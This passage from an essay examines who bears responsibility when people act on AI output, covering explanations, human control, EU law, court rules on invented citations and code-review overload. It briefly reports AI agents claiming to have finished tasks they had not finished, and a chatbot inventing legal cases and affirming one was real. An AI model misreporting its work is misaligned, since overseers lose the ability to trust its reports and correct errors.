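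Baum and colleagues know that a neural network may contain nothing that resembles these reasons. They suggest taking the reasons from a simpler model that approximates the network, like the ones LIME builds, so their proposal depends on whether such approximations are faithful.

### Can a track record settle it?

Herbert could simply ask which of them is usually right. Suppose the question is whether a candidate belongs on the shortlist, that Herbert answers correctly 80 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 candidates, one would expect:

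| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Herbert right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Herbert wrong** | 18 | 2 |

In the table, Herbert and the system disagree about 26 candidates, and the system is right about 18 of these, or 69 percent. If Herbert knows this, he has a good reason to follow the system when they disagree, even though he can't see why it disagrees. The recommendation is also useful when they agree. They are right about 72 of the 74 candidates they agree on, so agreement should raise Herbert's confidence from 80 percent to about 97 percent.

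Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help in some situations. They reply that Herbert and the system may have equally good records, in which case each would be right in half of their disagreements. They also point out that track records are hard to establish for tasks such as hiring, because the company never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's doctoral thesis, argues against the need for explanations and describes what a doctor would have to know to use a system's track record properly. She would need the system's accuracy on the narrowest group of similar cases for which figures exist, not just its overall accuracy. She would also need to know her own accuracy on such cases, which few doctors know, and how much weight to give an adviser who is better, worse or about as good as she is. A hospital could make this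 easier by using past cases to test policies such as always following the system or following it only for certain diseases, then telling its doctors which worked best.

This is a good answer where people eventually learn the right diagnosis, so Baum and colleagues' argument from disagreement is stronger for hiring than for much of medicine. But even in hiring, equal records don't make every choice arbitrary. Keeping April on the shortlist requires the company to hold another interview, while dropping her might wrong her and lose the company a good candidate. So Herbert has a reason to keep her when he can't tell whether he or the system is right, and the interview might give him information that neither had.

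A track record helps Herbert less in the first version of the case. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, he can defend his decision to rely on it, but he still doesn't know that he is discriminating in April's case.

### Knowingly taking a risk

People are often responsible for harm they couldn't foresee in detail, because they knew they were taking a risk. If an electrician had warned the woman that her light switch sometimes electrocuted the neighbours, she couldn't excuse herself by saying she didn't know it would happen this time. Herbert may know that hiring systems can have hidden biases, and in Baum and colleagues' second version of the case, he does.

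Suppose bias decides one in every 100 of the system's rejections, and Herbert approves 300 rejections in a year. The chance that he is discriminating in any one case is only 1 percent, but the chance that he discriminates against at least one person during the year is about 95 percent, if the cases are independent (1 − 0.99^300). If he knows this, he knows that his way of working will almost certainly wrong somebody. He could be responsible for continuing to work that way, even though he could not have known that April would be the victim.

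Baum and colleagues' account allows for this. They count it as progress that Herbert, once proxies make him suspicious, can know his decision "may very well be discriminatory", so they don't require certainty. A specific warning about April differs in degree from the general knowledge that no system is perfect, and gives him a much stronger reason to stop.

Ignorance also excuses people only if they aren't to blame for being ignorant. Mishra gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know a treatment because he wasn't paying attention when his medical school taught it. If a hospital teaches its doctors how to weigh a system's advice and one of them ignores what he learned, he can't plead ignorance when a patient is harmed. But Mishra thinks a doctor may deserve less blame if learning what he needed would have required research far outside medicine. The philosopher Babushkina is stricter in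 *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. She argues that users remain free to look for information, because an AI system doesn't coerce them as a gun to the head would. They may therefore be to blame for knowing too little, unless somebody deceived or forced them.

None of this applies to a user who made reasonable enquiries and took a reasonable risk. Such a user is like the doctor in the first section whose patient had an allergy that no test could have revealed. A culpability gap may remain, but people already accept such gaps in medicine, where they still expect the doctor to explain what happened and help put it right.

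### Control without explanations

The theory of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018, is another attempt to close responsibility gaps. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio explain its two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to reflect the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to change when those reasons change. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and to be aware of her moral responsibility for it.

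Here "system" includes the machine and the people and institutions around it. A car that brakes and merges correctly may still fail to track its driver's reasons if she wants to get home safely but it is designed to get her there fast.

Neither condition mentions explanations of particular outputs. A user can learn what a tool can do from training and test results, which would help meet the tracing condition. To check one aspect of tracking, Herbert's company could submit a thousand pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. If the rankings differed, the system would be responding to something that should make no difference. The company could learn this without knowing how the system arrived at any ranking. But it would also have to vary universities and postcodes, and it might still miss a bias that affected only applicants with an unusual combination of traits.

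Baum and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of meaningful human control propose to meet its conditions without explanations, but they are less optimistic that this can secure responsibility for fully autonomous systems. They also note that meaningful human control starts from whether people had enough control, while their own argument starts from what people could know. They think giving reasons to a human in the loop may be one way to achieve meaningful human control.

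An explanation alone can't give a user control. If a hospital punished doctors for overriding a system, a doctor might understand its advice perfectly and still have no real power to reject it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that patients need some control too. They argue that a system that helps doctors manage pain can wrong patients if their knowledge of their own condition doesn't properly influence how it works. That is a failure of tracking, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and explaining the system's output to the doctor wouldn't correct it.

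### When the explanation is wrong

Suppose the system recommends rejecting April because of her race, but the explanation Herbert sees is that people with her profile tend to leave within a year. He finds this plausible and rejects her. Under the epistemic condition, he is still not responsible for discriminating, because he was in no position to know that he was doing it. The explanation may only have made him less likely to question the recommendation.

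Baum and colleagues rule out such explanations by definition. A reason explanation must refer to information that really contributed to the recommendation, and a simpler model that stands in for the system must match its behaviour closely enough. *Critical Engagement* likewise counts an explained system as transparent only if the explanation closely matches how the system works. In that paper, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu compare a language model that invents plausible justifications for another system's advice to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Patients would learn little from his speeches, because he would have defended the opposite decisions just as well.

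Definitions can't solve the problem that Herbert can't check for himself whether an explanation is faithful. He has to rely on the supplier's tests or an accreditation. But in the first version of the case he was already relying on an accreditation that the system was unbiased, and Baum and colleagues held that this left him unable to know what he was doing. If accreditation of the system wasn't enough, it is hard to see why accreditation of its explanations should be, unless the explanations also give him something he can check, such as a job history he can compare with April's CV.

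### The user as a crumple zone

Baum and colleagues worry that nobody will be to blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

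One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

For Baum and colleagues, one advantage of a human in the loop is that there is "at least one easily detectable and plausible candidate" for direct responsibility. Elish's cases show the danger in this, because the person who is easiest to find may not have had the most control. Both sides could cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Baum and colleagues call the safety driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. The US National Transportation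 Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that the car's software never correctly identified the pedestrian and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

The epistemic condition gives users some protection from blame. If Herbert had no explanation and no other way to discover the bias, Baum and colleagues would say it is wrong to blame him for discriminating, even if blaming him would be convenient for his company. This protection weakens once the company shows him an explanation.

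In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that when a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may blame the system and overlook its designers. They also fear that people will blame whoever receives an explanation, because it makes the recipient look as if they had control. Their main concern is for vulnerable people who are subject to a system's decisions, such as patients, but the same worry plainly applies to professionals. A company could give people explanations and then use those people as scapegoats, so Lima and colleagues want binding regulation to keep designers responsible. Their prediction about how people will assign blame needs testing.

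If most competent clinicians miss a sign that a model is biased, it seems unfair to blame one of them for missing it. One could argue that the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were still responsible for following the biased model, because the explanations on the screen showed evidence of the bias and so put them in a position to know about it. But a hospital that displayed these explanations would have prevented few errors and made it much easier to blame its staff.

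A user's responsibility depends on what they could reasonably have noticed in the circumstances. If Herbert has 240 applications to process in an eight-hour day, he has two minutes for each. A list of ten factors may technically give him access to the system's reasons, but the company can't fairly expect him to spot every proxy for race.

### Critical engagement and vigilance

*Critical Engagement* makes a more modest case for explanations than Baum and colleagues do. It doesn't claim that doctors need explanations to be justified in using AI, and it allows that an opaque system may be preferable if it is more accurate. But it describes a dilemma for a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system known to be better than most doctors. She can keep to her own view and probably choose the worse treatment, or defer to the system without knowing what was wrong with her judgement.

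An explanation can help her out of this difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor learns that a system recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic predisposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In April's case, the same kind of information was a sign of discrimination. The explanation gives the user something specific to investigate, though it doesn't settle whether the system found a relevant factor or discriminated.

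Lim and colleagues also discuss an explanation that seems useless. A system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, largely because the patient likes badminton. His liking for badminton might be a crude measure of fitness or an accident of the training data, and neither he nor his doctor can tell which. Lim and colleagues answer that designers should make clear how such factors affect the recommendation and that doctors need training in how to respond. Until that happens, the doctor has an explanation but still can't engage with the system's reasoning. They leave open the possibility that "the AI model said so" is sometimes an adequate account of a decision. That seems right when the doctor can add that the model has performed well on similar patients.

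A user has duties before anything goes wrong. Babushkina complains that debates about AI mostly concern whom to blame after harm occurs, when a responsible person should ask how to avoid it. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal who has only a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The classifier has an excellent record but, like the husky classifier described earlier, it relies on snow in the background. According to Babushkina, the adopter must evaluate the output as a reason for acting, which includes asking how the classifier arrives at its estimates and what gives it authority. He owes this to the people at home, whom a wolf could hurt.

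An analyst with hundreds of flags an hour can't do this for each one. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper whose title means "let the user beware", proposes a less demanding standard. It describes one kind of trust as an attitude of not questioning whether a thing is doing its job. A user may trust an AI system in this way as long as she remains vigilant, meaning ready to suspend her trust when she sees signs of a malfunction. She doesn't have to search for those signs, since constant searching would be incompatible with trust.

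This is a more realistic standard for everyday work, but it helps only if malfunctions produce signs the user can recognise. The person adopting the animal never sees the photograph, so he could be perfectly vigilant and still notice nothing. Whoever supplies the classifier would have to tell him about the snow.

### Agents that act without waiting for approval

All these accounts assume that a person sees a recommendation before she acts on it. But an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps itself, often acts without first showing anyone a recommendation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved each action, but if she only checked overall patterns from time to time,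 she might discover a harm after it was done.

They propose that the user exercise much of her control before the agent acts, by writing down what it is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Later she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. She may find, for example, that it has been declining students' requests for supervision, which shows that she forgot to tell it how much she values supervising students.

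If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, Baum, Kiener and colleagues hold the user to what they call strict moral answerability, whether or not she foresaw that email. She must justify the instructions she gave and the checks she made, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She owes this account even if she was not at fault, and owing it doesn't imply that she deserves blame.

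This is a weaker form of responsibility than the one Baum and his earlier co-authors wanted for Herbert. It doesn't require the user to have had an explanation of each action at the time, but she does need readable records afterwards that show how the agent's actions relate to her instructions. The agent's own account may not be enough. Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the computer showed they had not finished. They conclude that people shouldn't yet deploy a high-risk agent if nobody can provide adequate records for it.

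Strict answerability could become another crumple zone if a university treated her duty to explain as an admission of guilt. Baum, Kiener and colleagues try to prevent this by giving separate duties to others. The supplier must build an agent that people can oversee, and the organisation that deploys it must choose a competent person to oversee it. A student who lost his supervision meetings could then ask her what she had told the agent about students and how often she had checked it. He could also ask the university why it had given her an agent whose mistakes she couldn't see.

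## How do law and professional rules divide responsibility?

Suppose a radiologist in an EU country reads a chest scan with the help of a system that marks possible tumours. The system marks nothing, she sees no tumour, and she signs a report that the lungs are clear. Fourteen months later the patient learns that he has lung cancer, and a second radiologist finds the tumour on the old scan. He might blame the radiologist, the hospital that deployed the system or the firm that supplied it. A court has to decide who pays, using rules that lawmakers wrote at different times and for different purposes.

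### Supplier and deployer under the AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices, as well as systems used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act's term for the supplier is "provider".

Article 13 requires the supplier to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must also write instructions that give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so a supplier could probably comply without offering heat maps or Shapley values, though it couldn't leave out a known weakness. Giving priority to known weaknesses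 seems sensible, since descriptions of where a system fails have helped users catch errors more reliably than most explanations have.

Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A supplier might try to maintain that awareness with an on-screen warning, but general warnings did little in the experiments described earlier.

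Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. The patient with the missed tumour came back after 14 months, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record of what the system showed.

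The Act lists no separate duties for the radiologist. If she ran a private practice, she would be the deployer, but because she is an employee, the hospital must train and support her. Her duty of care to the patient comes from national law and the rules of her profession.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break the rules, but the Act doesn't entitle an injured patient to compensation.

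### What the affected person can ask

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, in practice it probably depends on the postponed dates too.

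A rejected loan applicant could use Article 86, but the patient probably couldn't. The article covers only the uses on the Act's list, whereas a system that reads scans normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The right creates a practical problem for the loan officer, because the bank can't explain what part a score played unless the supplier has told it what the score means.

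The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice had to interpret that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

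The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Because the explanation must describe what was actually done with her data, a plausible story about why people in general fail credit checks would not be enough either. The court in effect requires some faithfulness, though it set no test for it.

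Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no comparable procedure, and his lawyers never learned how COMPAS weighted his answers.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't avoid the right by having an employee approve every score. But the radiologist examined the scan herself, so the patient would struggle to argue that the system decided. The more a professional relies on her own judgement, the more the affected person must look to her for the reasons.

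### Compensation for defective software

A patient who wants compensation from the supplier will usually have to show that its product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

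A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a system that finds every tumour. The patient would need evidence about how the system performs, and the supplier holds most of it.

The directive deals with this in two stages. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

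- the supplier fails to disclose what the court ordered,
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Even if none of these applies, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because the product is technically complex. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

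The sub-postmasters couldn't get the records they needed to rebut the presumption that Horizon was working. Under the directive, a company that withholds such records in a compensation claim risks the opposite presumption, so secrecy disadvantages the party that can disclose the records. The directive wouldn't have helped the sub-postmasters at their criminal trials.

Opacity can therefore count against a supplier, although the patient still has to show that a defect is likely. Durán's reliability indicators would be useful evidence for either side. A supplier could rebut the presumption with strong test results from hospitals like this one, without explaining what the network did with this scan.

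The directive covers only the manufacturer and, in some cases, others in the supply chain, such as importers. National law still governs claims that the hospital or the radiologist was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What lawyers certify

Courts have usually placed the whole responsibility for a false citation on the lawyer who filed it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research and had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The other signed the brief without reading the cases because he had worked with the first for decades and trusted him. The judge objected that the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's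 output and that they stood by the cases after their opponents couldn't find them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

In England, the High Court heard two such cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings. It also held that written guidance was not enough and that managing partners and heads of chambers had to take practical measures to prevent such filings. This makes the firm partly answerable for how its lawyers use the tools, whereas the supplier played no part in either case.

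Invented citations remain common. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports more than 2,046 recorded instances of parties filing erroneous authorities, 1,397 of them in the United States. The problem may be easing. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the data consultant Damien Charlotin finds fewer cases this year than last, which Charlotin credits to better models and more awareness of the problem. Penalties vary widely. Times Leader's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* describes a Mississippi case in which a federal judge punished lawyers on both sides and barred two of them from the district's federal court for two years.

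In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules already requires anyone who signs a filing to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mercante v. Tarzia* (October 2026), a judge in Brooklyn interpreted this as a duty to read the authorities one cites. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), she found that a lawyer had broken the rule by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction. Sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary and must go no further than deterrence requires.

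Some judges want a more explicit certification. In *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida proposed adding to Rule 11 a certification that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She hoped that individual judges would then no longer need to issue their own orders about AI. EIN Presswire's *Supreme Court amends rules to address AI use in court filings* reports that Florida's Supreme Court had just adopted similar wording for the state's courts, with sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The federal Advisory Committee on Civil Rules put an AI certificate on its agenda for 21 October 2026. Baker Botts reports that the agenda materials advised against one, on the ground that Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need.

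Lawyers are already forbidden to cite invented cases, but a new certificate might change what they do if it told them exactly what to check. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit has gone furthest in this direction. Under its Rule 46.5, which applies from 1 January 2027, a signature certifies that a human has independently verified that the cited authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports the point it is cited for, and that the document complies with other rules and ethical duties. The court first proposed to cover only documents prepared with generative AI, but according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), the final version applies whether or not anyone used AI.

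Dropping the AI condition avoids having to define AI, a problem that delayed Rule 707. It also covers the same mistakes when people make them. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt an AI certificate and reminded lawyers of their existing duties, but its notice mistakenly cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* points out that reading the cited rule would have exposed the mistake.

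The requirement that authorities support the argument is stricter than Florida's, because a language model can attribute an invented holding to a real case. But none of these certificates ensures that a draft includes the strongest case on the lawyer's side. They mostly cover things a lawyer can check in an afternoon, which is probably why courts feel able to enforce them strictly.

### What authors answer for

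Scientific journals have reached a similar position on authorship. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a few papers listed it as a co-author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, responded in 2023 that chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. *Nature* and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, gave much the same reason. Authors may use the tools, but they must disclose that use and take responsibility for the result.

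These rules draw the same distinction as the first section, between relying on a thing and trusting a person. A chatbot may contribute more to a paper than some of its authors, but it can't take responsibility for answering critics or correcting errors.

The medical editors say each author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about any part of it. Authors needn't have checked everything themselves, but each should know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. This works quite well for the team of 80 physicists, because a member who can't check the electronics can name someone who can. The rule is less suited to a team with an opaque classifier. Someone can investigate a complaint by testing the classifier again, but, as Koskinen argues, perhaps nobody can explain why it sorted a particular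 case as it did.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctors have no equivalent of the false citation, which is always wrong and easy to prove. In many US malpractice cases, a jury decides whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would. Few juries have yet considered advice from AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to imagine being jurors.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving standard treatment brought no similar protection. The participants seem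 to have valued both ordinary practice and agreement with the AI system.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, studied a situation closer to the missed tumour. They told 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI system had found. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

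| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when she had overruled a correct AI warning, but they were not significantly more lenient when the AI had missed the same thing she did. In another version of the brain bleed story, telling jurors that half of the system's flags were false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. When the AI had found nothing, telling them that only 1 percent of its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share from 50.0 to 34.0 percent. The changes were smaller for lung cancer.

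The false alarm rate deserves that weight, because a radiologist who accepted every flag from this system would be wrong half the time. Without the figure, jurors see only the one flag that turned out to be right. A radiologist who expects jurors to reason like this has a motive to protect herself by following up every flag, which would put patients through unnecessary tests. But these participants each read a short summary alone. Real jurors hear experts for both sides and deliberate together, and in much of Europe judges decide such cases without a jury.

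### When there is more output than anyone can check

All these rules assume that the person who signs had a realistic chance to check the output. The lawyer in *Mata* plainly did, since he could have looked up a handful of cases before filing. The assumption is weaker when AI makes the number of outputs grow faster than the number of people who can assess them.

The best evidence so far comes from software companies. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review and approve before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

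The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

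The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. If a reviewer once spent half an hour on a typical change and now had to review twice as many changes in the same time, she would have 15 minutes for 61 lines and would have to read about three and a half times as fast.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This gives some reason to think that the missing reviews had been catching little. But these measures don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, where developers chose when to adopt the tools, so it can't show exactly how much of the increase AI caused.

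*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides further evidence. It analysed tens of thousands of pull requests in each quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to check.

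There is a good argument for holding a person to a duty she can't carry out when she controls how much there is to check. A lawyer who can check 20 citations a day can decline to file a brief with 200, and she doesn't have to let a model write it. If courts accepted lack of time as an excuse, they would reward lawyers for checking less. Clients and opponents also have no other protection, since they don't see how the lawyer worked.

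This argument doesn't apply to an employee whose manager sets the pace. The engineers in the study didn't choose the target, and any who still spent half an hour on each change would have fallen behind. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) argues that accountability has to rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. An approver with two minutes per item has neither, whatever her formal role. Her manager has more control, because he can slow the work down, hire reviewers or decide which outputs may go out unchecked.

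It would be fairer to assign the duty to check according to who has the power to make checking possible. The approver would still have to use her time sensibly, report when it wasn't enough, and refuse to certify checks she hadn't made. The organisation would answer for the rest. Article 26 of the AI Act is a step towards this because it requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, although no court has decided whether "support" includes enough time. The High Court's demand for action by managing partners is another step. Under the certificate rules, however, a junior lawyer with an unreasonable deadline signs the same promise as the partner who set it, so she could easily become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

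### One missed tumour, three parties

The radiologist's case shows how these duties depend on one another. Suppose her hospital takes 1,000 scans, of which ten show lung cancer. The system marks nine of those ten, along with 41 scans of healthy people, and leaves 950 unmarked. The patient's scan is the one with cancer that it missed. At four minutes for each careful second reading, the radiologists would need about 63 hours to reread all the unmarked scans and find his tumour.

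Suppose the supplier's tests had shown that the system mostly misses tumours in lungs with old scars, and suppose 80 of the unmarked scans show such scars. Rereading those 80 would take a little over five hours, so a check that was impractical would become manageable if the supplier disclosed the weakness.

**The supplier** is in the worst position if it knew about the weakness and left it out of the instructions. Once Article 13 applies to medical devices, that omission would break a mandatory rule, and the patient could use the breach to have the court presume a defect. The patient might not have to wait until 2028, because existing medical device rules already require suppliers to warn of known risks. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less because someone else also contributed to the harm, so the radiologist's mistake wouldn't reduce what the supplier owed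 the patient. The supplier could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

The hospital carries more of the responsibility if the supplier gave the warning and nobody passed it on, or if managers allowed one minute per scan because the system was supposed to save time. The patient would probably sue for negligence under national law and could cite Article 26 as evidence of what a careful hospital does. He would want the staffing plan and training records, which may be better evidence of this failure than any explanation of the network's output.

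**The radiologist** is most likely to be held responsible if she knew about the scars and had time to look, but signed without looking. Her employer would often pay the damages, but a professional regulator could discipline her personally. If she had neither the warning nor the time, a court would ask whether a competent colleague in her position would have seen the tumour anyway. The second radiologist's finding is weak evidence of this, because he knew the patient had cancer and where to look.

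In each version, the patient must also show that the delay harmed him. If the tumour was already incurable when she signed the report, he may receive little compensation, however careless anyone was.

All three may also have done what the rules require. The supplier disclosed everything it knew, the hospital trained its staff and gave them time, and the radiologist reread the scans of scarred lungs, but the patient's tumour was faint and his lungs had no scars. A court might then find that the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect and that nobody had been negligent. The patient might get no compensation, although the hospital would still owe him an account of what it had checked and why it had left his scan out of the second reading.
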